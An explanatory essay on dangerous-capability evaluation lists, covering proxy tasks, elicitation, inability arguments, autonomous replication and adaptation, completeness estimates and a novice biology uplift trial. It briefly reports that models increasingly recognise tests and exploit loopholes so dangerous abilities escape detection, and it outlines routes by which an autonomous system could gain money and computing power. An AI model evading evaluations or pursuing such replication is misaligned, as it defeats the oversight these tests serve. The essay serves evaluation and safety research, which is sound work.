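# Broad categories or narrow tests: the granularity tradeoff in dangerous-capability evaluation lists

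## How a feared outcome becomes a list of tests

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding a novice towards a biological weapon. The companies that train the most capable models run these tests before release, and government institutes and independent research groups run their own. Each tester works from a list of the abilities it fears and the exercises it uses to look for them. The entries range from very broad abilities, such as surviving and spreading without human help, to a single scored exercise on one computer. Whoever writes the list has to choose how finely to divide the danger, and the value of a reassuring result depends on that choice.

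Training gives a model its abilities, including some that nobody planned, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) separated two questions: whether a model is able to cause extreme harm (for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage), and whether it has a propensity to do so. An AI system has a dangerous capability if it could enable catastrophic harm, whether or not it tends to use that capability. Ability deserves separate attention because their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning and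 "self-proliferation". They did not claim that the list was exhaustive, and they deliberately left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, though they granted that those could matter too.

### The workflow

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, found one procedure behind the published safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has four steps:

1. Identify the ways in which an AI system could cause harm.
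2. Design proxy tasks that estimate the system's ability to use them.
3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, act: withhold the model, for instance, or stop training it until the risk is under control.

The first step produces threat models, which are accounts of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with which abilities. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give an example from computer security in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official fears that it would let software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure, then narrows the worry to developers whom the infrastructure operators already employ, and to the coming year. This changes which abilities matter. These insiders can already program and already know the target, so help with either adds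 little. They lack the skill to get from one machine to the more important ones on the same network, so that becomes the ability to test. Gekker and colleagues put the decision before the threat model, because nobody can judge whether a test is good enough without knowing what somebody will do with the result.

Evaluators need proxy tasks because they usually cannot test the feared act directly, for example by letting a model attack a real power station. A proxy task is a safe or cheaper exercise whose result stands in for the dangerous one, such as an attack on a simulated network. In an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, listed several obstacles to realistic tasks: law and ethics, the cost of computing, and the human supervision that a long exercise demands. It also said it was uncertain what abilities a harmful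 autonomous system would need, which makes it hard to say what the proxy should resemble.

A model can fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it a clumsy prompt, no tools or too little time. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training testers use to get a model's best performance. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual techniques, which include prompting the model to break a problem into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

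In separate guidelines on elicitation, METR (2024) based how hard testers should work to fix a failure on what kind of failure it is. Some failures are spurious, such as when a bug cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds but a little further training would remove the refusal. Testers should fix these or count the attempt as a success. Others are real, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical point and nobody knows an easy remedy. Testers should try to reduce these using a separate set of practice tasks, and count any that remain as failures in the final score. Some failures fall in between because they have an easy fix for one task that would hurt performance on others. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not tested by experiment whether failures fall into these kinds.

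Even diligent elicitation can miss dangerous behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

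The action in the last step is triggered by a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or take some other action. For their official, Gekker and colleagues suggested a threshold at which the AI system writes code that spreads through the network and does damage in 10% of attempts. They also said that any good threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure and correspond strongly to the threat, and that experts looking at the results should agree on whether the model has crossed it. These conditions conflict, because something small and definite is easier to measure and agree on, but something about as large as the threat corresponds to it better.

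### The unwritten inference

The four steps apply only to a model that succeeds at the proxy tasks, even though failure is the result a developer hopes to rely on. In practice, when a model fails, the developer deploys it. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that this assumes a model probably lacks the dangerous capabilities, and so is safe to deploy, if evaluators cannot get it to do well on the proxies.

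It helps to write this down. Let D stand for "the model can do the dangerous thing" and P for "the model can do the proxy tasks". The written rule is

if P, then act.

The unwritten one is

if not P, then not D,

which is logically the same as "if D, then P": anything able to do the dangerous thing could also do the proxies. Someone can follow the written rule scrupulously and have no reason at all to believe the unwritten one. An argument that a system is safe because tests show it cannot do the harm is an inability argument, and it stands or falls with the second rule (the conditions under which it holds are a longer matter). Ordinary usage hides the gap, since people say that a model "passed" its safety tests when what happened is that it failed the tasks.

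Deciding whether to train a larger model requires a further step, because evaluators can't test a model that does not exist yet. Instead, they test the current model for precursors, which are abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart noted that this works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for someone to notice them and stop.

### Four levels of granularity

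Granularity is how finely a list divides a feared outcome. Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, makes a good specimen, because METR published both a definition of it and a set of tasks to go with it. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

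- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it holds, into additional computing power;
- install itself on new systems (both its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and the software that lets it act) and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy fails and adopt another.

The definition does not require the system to be able to escape from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left that out deliberately, so that the concept would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights. They were concerned that once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone estimating the danger has to allow for years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might improve themselves or commit crude crimes on a very large scale.

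The same fear can enter a list at four levels.

| Level | What the item names | In the ARA example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The harm itself | Large numbers of AI copies, beyond human control, cause a catastrophe |
| Functional category | What the system could bring about, by whatever means | Autonomous replication and adaptation |
| Component capability | A skill thought to be one step towards it | Installing itself on new systems |
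| Task | An exercise with a starting state and a scoring rule | Installing a small open model on a rented server and confirming that it produces text |

The task in the last row is one of twelve that METR tried in 2023. Each had instructions for the model, instructions for preparing its environment, instructions for when a human overseer should step in and simulate part of the world, and criteria for judging the result complete, partly complete or not complete. Two people who read these should reach much the same verdict on the same attempt, which they couldn't be expected to do if given only the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation".

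The task leaves out much of the feared outcome, though. The testers supply a cloud account, so the model does not have to earn the money or persuade a company to take it as a customer. It installs somebody else's model rather than its own weights, and nobody tries to shut it down. Each omission is sensible because it makes the exercise cheaper, safer or easier to score, but it also makes the exercise less like the feared outcome.

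The subject matter doesn't determine how a capability should be divided into tests. Gekker and colleagues observed that finding weaknesses in software could count as one capability, or as many, one for each type of weakness, and that a suite covering every meaningfully different weakness would be impractical. They also listed possible subjects for a test: creating malicious code, writing malware, and writing code that evades the three most common security products of a certain kind. The last is far easier to score than the first, but it doesn't measure whether the code would work against a target that uses a different product.

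People easily confuse the levels. METR chose its twelve tasks to be easier than ARA, on the view that a system capable of ARA would manage most or all of them. That view supports a conclusion only when a system fails the tasks, which suggests that it isn't capable of ARA. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication and adaptation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reversed the inference and took the dozen tasks to "indicate ARA capabilities". One commenter there complained of a similar confusion at a higher level, saying that ARA began mainly as a concrete benchmark that roughly tracks other threats, and that readers came to treat it as a threat in its own right. If the commenter is right, the functional category was already a proxy for those other threats.

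### The part that will not divide

Three of the four abilities in METR's definition produce results that an examiner can check: money in an account, more rented computers, and a copy of the system running on a new machine. People can disagree about how realistic a test of these abilities is, but it is clear what a test would look like.

Changing strategy when one fails is different because it describes how a system responds to failure rather than a specific outcome. To test it, an examiner has to arrange a particular failure, for example by blocking the obvious way of opening an account, and see whether the model finds a way around it. The result shows only whether the model got past that obstacle. The definition, however, requires a general ability to find another route when the expected one is closed, including when the obstacle is one the examiner never thought of. A list of routes can't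 substitute for that ability, because a system that has it can find routes that aren't on the list.

This also affects the other three. METR gives freelance work and cybercrime as examples of ways to make money, but there are others. If a system cannot change strategy, an evaluator can learn a good deal about whether it can make money by testing it on those two. Failure at both is much weaker evidence about a system that can change strategy, because it may find another way.

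An evaluator can partly measure a model's ability to change strategy by putting many different obstacles in its way and counting how often it recovers. Any long exercise without a script also tests this ability a little. None of METR's twelve tasks was about changing strategy, but for one of its four agents, more than half of the uncompleted tasks ended in a loop, with the agent failing to try new ways of fixing the problem. Those agents ran on models from 2023. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* was citing Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of systems increasingly able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which presumably requires getting past some dead ends. But a recovery rate holds only for the kinds of obstacle in the sample. To extend it to other kinds, the evaluator needs a reason to think they are similar, and more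 tasks of the same sort will not provide one.

### What hangs on the choice

A broad item covers every way of doing the harm, including ways nobody foresaw, but it is hard to say which test would show that a model lacks the ability. Narrowing the item makes the test clear, but a model can then fail the test and still do the harm by some other route.

The decision is whether a reassuring result justifies releasing a model or training it further. METR listed four actions that might depend on a score: keeping the weights at all, despite the risk of theft; using the model inside the company; deploying it; and building an improved version. Some companies have tied such actions to risk tiers in advance. Under the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarised, the company would not release a model in its "high" tier and would stop developing one in its "critical" tier.

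Gekker and colleagues warned that a test that misses a dangerous ability leads to risky decisions, while one that is too strict needlessly holds back useful models and may erode trust in the tests by the time a real danger appears. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

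## What it would take for a list to be complete

If a model fails every test on a list even after testers have brought out its best performance, it lacks the skills on the list. It may still have the dangerous ability, because other skills might be enough for it.

### The route rule

A route to a dangerous function is a set of skills that together are enough to perform it. The function is within a system's reach if the system has every skill in at least one route, and out of reach if every route includes a skill the system lacks.

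Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI system can obtain computing power without human help in exactly three ways:

- earn money and rent servers;
- break into other people's machines;
- persuade somebody to lend it an account.

Evaluators find that the system can't earn money and can't break into machines. These two failures don't show that it is unable to obtain computing power, because nobody has tested persuasion and it might still get computing power that way. If the system had also failed a test of persuasion, the three failures together would have proved that it couldn't.

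In symbols, let S be the set of skills the system has, let R₁, …, Rₙ be the routes, and let F be the set of tested skills that the system turned out to lack. The function is within reach if and only if

Rᵢ ⊆ S for some i,

and the failed tests prove inability if and only if

F ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

In words, failed tests prove inability only if every route contains a tested skill that the system lacks.

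A complete list can therefore be short. The evaluators in the example didn't need to test whether the system can rent servers, because its inability to earn money already rules out that route. If every route required the same skill, one failed test of that skill would rule out the function. But a short list works only while the system keeps failing. Once the system learns to earn money, the evaluators have to test whether it can rent servers, and if it can, it could perform the function. One example of an inability argument in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) is that a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds. The paper predicts that early safety arguments for AI systems will take this form and that later ones will rely on it much less, because systems that keep improving will eventually cross the thresholds.

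Barnett and Thiergart require that success at a proxy task be necessary for success at the dangerous one. Failure on an unnecessary task does not prove that a model can't do the dangerous task, because at least one route to it doesn't require the proxy skill. The failure may still be some evidence, since a model that is bad at one thing is probably bad at similar things if skills tend to rise together. But that claim about how models develop needs its own support.

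Failing a task that draws on several skills also doesn't show which skill is missing. If a system fails an exercise that requires it both to earn money and to persuade somebody, evaluators learn only that it lacks at least one of those skills. They can't conclude that it is unable to persuade people, because it may have failed only at earning money.

Success on every component also doesn't prove that a system can do the whole task. The components may not include the ability to put them together, which involves deciding what to do next, remembering what is finished and noticing early mistakes before they ruin later work. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which is about AI agents that operate computers, observes that an agent can struggle to finish a long task in one attempt even when it can do every stage. The developers therefore divided the task into milestones and had the agent work on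 one at a time. Whenever an attempt passed a milestone's check, they saved the workspace and the agent's record of what it had done and learned, and the next stage started from there. Component scores can therefore overstate what an agent will achieve in one attempt, but someone who can save its progress and resume may still get it to complete the whole task.

### The capability graph

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out what evaluators must assume when they argue from failed tests to safety. Their main subject was the danger that an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, but their account of inability arguments applies to dangerous-capability tests in general. They describe most such evaluations as a procedure with four steps:

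1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities, with arrows for the ways in which they depend on or influence one another.
2. Write tasks that measure one or more of these capabilities.
3. Run the tasks, and turn each result into a probability that the model can do the task.
4. Combine these probabilities into one for the dangerous capability itself.

Evaluators usually don't draw the graph or assign the probabilities explicitly. Setting out the steps is still useful because it shows that a list can be incomplete in two different ways.

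What Balesni and colleagues call capability set completeness requires the graph to contain every capability that could allow the system to cause harm in a given setting. Task suite completeness requires the tests to cover every capability in the graph. Failing that, evaluators must be confident that poor performance on the tests they have is highly predictive of poor performance on the tests they lack. (The argument also needs realistic tasks and sufficient elicitation.)

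A developer can satisfy either condition without the other. A graph that includes all three routes to computing power is complete, but the tests are incomplete if the developer never tests persuasion. A developer who never thinks of persuasion can still test every capability in the graph, even though the graph is incomplete. Missing tests are much easier to discover than missing capabilities, because anyone can check the tests against the graph, but there is no reference to check the graph against.

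Balesni and colleagues suggest addressing missing tests by automating more of the work of writing evaluations and by studying how far ability on one test carries over to another. For missing capabilities, they suggest spending heavily on threat modelling, consulting diverse experts and updating the graph as new research appears. They add that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring that threat modelling is complete.

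*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British institute now called AISI, develops an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from risk models, derives proxy tasks from them, specifies the settings in which evaluators will run the tasks, and connects these to the results. It also divides the main claim into increasingly specific sub-claims. At each division a reviewer can ask whether anything is missing, although the layout can't guarantee that the sub-claims are exhaustive.

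The capability graph requires a test of every capability, whereas the route rule requires only one missing skill per route. The graph is also too loose, because an arrow from one capability to another doesn't show whether the first is indispensable or one option among several. "Earn money" and "rent servers" both lead to computing power, and a system taking that route needs both. "Break into machines" also leads there and is enough on its own. An evaluator who mistakes the options for joint requirements will take a single failure as proof of inability.

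*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) removes the ambiguity by using a graph in which an arrow can start from several capabilities and applies only when all of them are present. To find out what a system can reach, one starts with the set of capabilities it has, follows every arrow whose starting points are all in the set, adds whatever those arrows lead to, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system can reach a goal exactly when that goal is in the final set. This is the route rule, extended to include skills that a system acquires on the way.

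Spera uses the scheme to prove that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden goal and yet reach it together. If one agent can only earn money and the other can only rent servers, neither can obtain computing power alone, but the pair can. The mathematics is deliberately minimal, and Spera acknowledges that computer security has dealt with the same phenomenon for decades. Spera writes from a company, and a provisional patent covers the methods. Of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a joint dependency of this kind. The tasks were ordinary, so the figure may not hold for dangerous ones, but joint dependencies are evidently common. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose skills they are counting, because a graph that is complete for the model alone may be incomplete for the model together with its tools, its user and other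 models.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Under the route rule, a system either has a skill or lacks it, but most test results are success rates. Suppose a dangerous function takes five steps, the list contains one method for each step, and the model succeeds with each method half the time in tests. If success at each step is independent of success at the others, the model's chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

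Now suppose that every step has two more methods, which nobody listed. The model is equally good at these, and it can try all three. It then fails a step only when all three methods fail, so its chance of passing the step is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. Its chance of passing all five steps is 0.875⁵, or about 51%. The evaluators' measurements would not change, so they would still report 3%.

The jump from 3% to 51% depends on the three methods failing independently. If they all fail for the same reason, three methods are no better than one, and the figure goes back to 3%. An evaluator who has found one method therefore needs to know how many others exist and whether they all depend on the same ability.

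Steps can also share a cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step case in which a single hidden condition, present with probability r, decides whether every attempt succeeds. Testers who examine each step separately will measure r for both. Multiplying the results gives r², but the true chance of completing both steps is r. For five such steps at 50% each, multiplication gives about 3% when the true figure is 50%, even if no method is missing from the list.

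| Methods at each step | What succeeds or fails together | Chance of passing one step | Chance of passing all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing | 50% | About 3% |
| Three | Nothing | 87.5% | About 51% |
| Three | The three methods within a step | 50% | About 3% |
| One | All five steps | 50% | 50% |

In the same example, three methods at each of five steps give 3⁵ = 243 routes, and the list contains one of them. Even if the model can't use any of the five listed methods, 2⁵ = 32 routes avoid them all, so the five failures don't prove that it can't perform the function. But if the model can't use any of the three methods at a single step, it can't perform the function, however good it is at the other four, provided that those three are the only methods for that step. An evaluator should therefore look for the step with the fewest alternatives and test that one thoroughly.

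In the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, evaluators divide a task into ordered stages, measure the success rate at each stage with the earlier ones already done, and multiply the rates. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared these estimates with real success rates on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o but with GPT-3.5-turbo on the easier ones. They took 100 samples at each stage and 100 complete runs. When they counted a complete run as successful only if the model produced the expected result at every stage in the expected order, the estimates agreed well with the real rates, and only one task fell outside its 97.5% confidence interval. When they counted any run that ended in the right answer, the method underestimated the real rates, and seven tasks fell outside.

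Højmark and colleagues attribute the difference to solution paths that the fixed sequence leaves out. They had picked tasks in which each stage depends on the one before, which should have favoured the method, and they expect the error to grow with more complicated work. The models are long out of date, but better models won't remove the error, because it comes from how the method treats alternative paths. A model that knows more ways to solve a task will presumably depart from the fixed sequence more often.

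A model can fail every test of a step that it is sometimes able to do. One that succeeds three times in ten will still fail ten attempts in a row about one time in 35. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a task with four steps, where the system has failed all ten attempts at each. They calculate how many attempts a deployed system could make while evaluators remain 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is 169 (or 185, by a computer-assisted calculation) if every failure sends the system back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already passed. These figures assume that all four steps are required, that no alternative route exists, and that the system does no better at any step in real use than it did in the tests. The researchers point out that the tests do not show whether deployment meets these assumptions.

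### The argument for broad items

The argument that broader items are more likely to be complete has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A list is complete if its items cover every route to the feared outcome.
2. A broad item names a result, so it covers every route to that result, including routes nobody has thought of.
3. A narrow item names one skill or one exercise, so it covers only the routes that depend on it.
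4. The people who write lists do not know all the routes.
5. Therefore a list that names the result is more likely to be complete than a list of the known ways of reaching it.

Premises 1 to 3 are true more or less by definition. Premise 4 is a factual claim, and Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence for it. They listed the stages of ten fairly orderly tasks and still missed paths that the models took. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might overcome this gap in their knowledge when the concern is human misuse. Evaluators would need to find the routes malicious people would find, which is hard (especially if those people work for a state) but conceivable. But an autonomous AI system may notice routes that no human would, and may succeed without being good at the proxy tasks.

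The conclusion follows when we compare a broad item with the narrow items that fall under it. If a developer replaces "can earn money by freelance work" and "can earn money by cybercrime" with "can earn money", the new item covers every route that the old ones did and perhaps some more, so the change can't make the list less complete. The argument doesn't apply to two lists on different subjects.

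The broadest possible list has one item, "any ability to cause a catastrophe". It is complete because it covers every route to catastrophe, but it gives a tester nothing to run. The argument therefore seems to lead to a list that is useless for testing.

The problem is that "cover" has two meanings. A broad item covers a route if any system able to follow the route has the ability the item names. A test covers a route if the route requires the tested skill, so a system that lacks the skill can't follow it. The argument concerns the wording of items, but a reassuring result depends on tests. In Balesni and colleagues' terms, the item "any ability to cause a catastrophe" completes the graph by itself, but people still have to choose all the tests for it, and they can miss whatever a narrow list would have missed.

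Broad wording still has some practical value. If a model fails every narrow test, a developer whose list also contains the broad item has to explain why those failures show that the model lacks the broad ability. A list of only narrow tests would require nothing further. Broad wording also lets people act on a newly discovered route without first amending the list.

A list made up entirely of broad items can also omit a whole category. Suppose a developer checks, in the broadest terms, whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and whether it can replicate itself, but checks nothing to do with biology. Broader wording within those two subjects won't make the list complete. A list of twenty narrow tasks that included one on biology would cover biological weapons better. Premise 2 is only that an item covers the routes to the result it names, and somebody still has to think of the results.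 Shevlane and colleagues listed nine and did not claim to have thought of them all. Breadth probably helps a little here, because reviewers can check a dozen categories for omissions more easily than several hundred tasks.

Dividing harms into categories creates one more gap. A model that is fairly persuasive and fairly good at breaking into networks might fall below the threshold for each ability, yet combine the two to do what neither would allow alone.

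### Proof, expert review and the rate of new discoveries

In a few cases an evaluator can prove inability without any list. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose architecture and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio. They warn that arguments based on what a system lacks get harder to make as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system might acquire the missing tool itself. For dangerous functions in the open world, nobody has a catalogue of routes to check a graph against, so evaluators can support the claim that the graph is complete but cannot prove it.

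To support a claim that a list is complete, Balesni and colleagues recommend review by a diverse set of experts, presumably because ten specialists with the same training who find nothing to add may share a blind spot. Even a diverse panel offers little protection against routes that only an AI system would notice.

Repeated testing can also provide evidence that a list is complete. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which treats coverage of the relevant capabilities as a matter of "content validity", notes that stress testing may uncover important capabilities that an initial assessment missed. Many rounds of testing that uncover no such capabilities offer some reassurance, but if every round uncovers another, the list is incomplete.

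Statisticians can estimate how often something missing from a list will turn up. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, now known as Good–Turing estimation, for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. Its simplest form divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If 200 sightings include 10 species that appeared only once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 5%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies this reasoning to the conditions a machine-learning system may meet after deployment.

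*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the ways in which AI agents fail. This version gives an upper bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the bound is low enough. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. A language model had identified failures in these sessions, and the researchers sorted them into 538 kinds. At the start, the chance that a session would contain a new kind of failure was around 15%. Certifying that this chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average.

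That much testing gives only modest assurance, and the method is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores how much harm a failure causes, and that no sampling method can bound the expected harm from events too rare to appear in the sample if the harm they could cause has no upper limit. The sample also has to resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, but nobody knows how often a malicious user would attempt each route to a weapon. Inability arguments face a further obstacle because evaluators find routes by observing successes, and the model in question has failed. Evaluators could instead collect routes from human experts or a more capable model, but the estimate would then cover only the routes those sources tend to find.

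The estimate also depends on granularity, because someone has to decide what counts as a new kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* treats defining the states that serve as species as a key step in its method. Li and colleagues construct an extreme case in which every failure counts as new, so the chance of meeting a new one stays at 5% however long testing continues. They note that a valid procedure may be able to stop sooner with a very coarse classification. Someone who sorted all routes into "uses a computer" and "does not" would stop finding new kinds almost at once, but would know no more than before about which routes the tests had missed.

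## Why broad capability categories are hard to measure

An evaluator whose list contains a broad item, such as "can help an amateur make a biological weapon", has to find out whether a particular model can do it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives three reasons why this is hard:

- The wording is abstract, so people can disagree about what would count.
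- Evaluators often can't run the whole act, because it would be unethical or too expensive.
- Evaluators can't test constantly, so a model might cross the threshold between one test and the next. Realistic trials suffer most from this, because they take months.

Solving one of these problems doesn't solve the others. A perfect definition of a biological weapon wouldn't make it acceptable to build one as a test, and a safe substitute test may still take months to run.

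### What would count

Google DeepMind's example is a threshold for a model that can help an amateur build a bioweapon and so "meaningfully" increase the harm they can do. Someone has to decide how large an increase is meaningful and which weapons are in scope before anyone can write a test.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, show how many decisions it takes to measure a broad capability. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) For biological weapons, they define a non-expert as someone who has passed at least one relevant college-level course but hasn't finished a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons, they set no minimum and allow at most two courses. An attack is in scope if it aims at 100 or more casualties. These choices are reasonable, but different ones could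 change the result, since a model that helps a third-year biology student might be useless to someone who has never studied biology.

Even "uplift", the usual word for how much a model improves what people can do, has no fixed meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance, while the British AI institute uses it for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has applied it to differences between versions of a model. "Uplift" results from different organisations may therefore not be comparable.

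### Six candidate tripwires

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to word broad capabilities so that a tester could use them. A tripwire is his term for an ability that would oblige a developer to have strong and possibly costly safeguards in place, so it is a kind of capability threshold. He proposed six and presented them as a starting point for discussion. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

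| Tripwire | What the AI system could do | What a tester must still settle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | Advise a non-expert as well as a human expert could, giving that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon | How likely is "substantial" |
| Advanced chemical and biological weapons | Bring several moderately resourced state programmes up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Which programmes and which team |
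| Cyber operations | Bring a moderately resourced state programme up to the level of the best intelligence services | Which abilities to compare |
| Software vulnerabilities | Dramatically speed up the discovery of valuable new weaknesses or ways to exploit them | How much faster is "dramatic" |
| Persuasion | Dramatically increase what professional persuasion achieves per dollar | How much more is "dramatic" |
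| AI research | Do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | How much faster than in 2022–2024 |

When a tripwire needs a number, he generally gives an example in a footnote and leaves the final choice to whoever makes the commitment.

He chose the six by five criteria:

1. A plausible threat model connects the ability to a risk that society doesn't already face.
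2. Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If a cheap fix would do, nobody needs to commit to anything in advance.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. He looked for a real possibility of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.
4. The description can guide the design of the hardest test that evaluators could run in practice.
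5. The ability might appear fairly soon.

An attack that injured 150 people would be in scope for Gupta and colleagues but would almost certainly fall short of Karnofsky's damage figures, even though both are trying to identify catastrophes.

Requiring a tripwire to guide the design of a test favours dangers that somebody already knows how to measure. Karnofsky chose his persuasion tripwire partly because it suits concrete evaluation. He left planning, coordination and evasion of oversight as possibilities for later, and dropped some other abilities because an existing tripwire seemed a good early warning for them. So although the items on his list are broad, the list is incomplete, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

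The six categories also differ in how hard they are to test. To test persuasion, researchers can show some volunteers conventional advertising and let others talk to an AI system, then compare the cost of each changed vote. To test cyber operations, experts can attack organisations that have agreed to be attacked, but no equivalent test would be acceptable for releasing a pathogen.

Karnofsky thought vague thresholds were workable for the models of 2024. If a model can't answer questions about pathogens, it is far from the threshold on almost any reading of "meaningfully", so evaluators don't have to agree on one. Once a model answers them well, the test can't establish whether it is dangerous, because answering questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through the work. Evaluators then need a harder test, and which one they need depends on how they read the threshold.

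Biology has reached that stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that the best models score about 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions, compared with about 22% for human experts.

### A trial with 153 novices

For the first tripwire, Karnofsky would ultimately want an experiment that compares two groups of determined people without expertise as they try to make and release a weapon, one group with the model and one without. Since nobody can run that experiment, he suggested laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials.

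In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest trial of this kind at the time. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked.

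All participants first took a four-hour course in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The five tasks were proxies for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Before the trial, the researchers chose completing all of the middle three tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with access to AI models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

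| Outcome | Success with models ÷ success without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing the virus | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

A ratio above 1 means the group with models did better. Every interval includes 1, so none of these results shows that the models helped, but most are compatible with a large benefit.

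Less direct measures suggest some benefit from the models. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. That group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, against 62.5% of those without. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large (P = 0.025), but the researchers made several comparisons and didn't correct for that.

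The trial was imprecise because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but only nine people across both groups finished. At the success rates they observed, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main outcome has the same upper limit by coincidence.)

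### What the interval allows an official to conclude

If the statistical model's assumptions are right, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being between 0.74 and 2.62. An official can therefore conclude that these AI models probably did not triple a novice's chance of success at a typical task, but not that they gave no help. In the same analysis, the probability of some benefit is 85.5%, and a doubling is well inside the interval.

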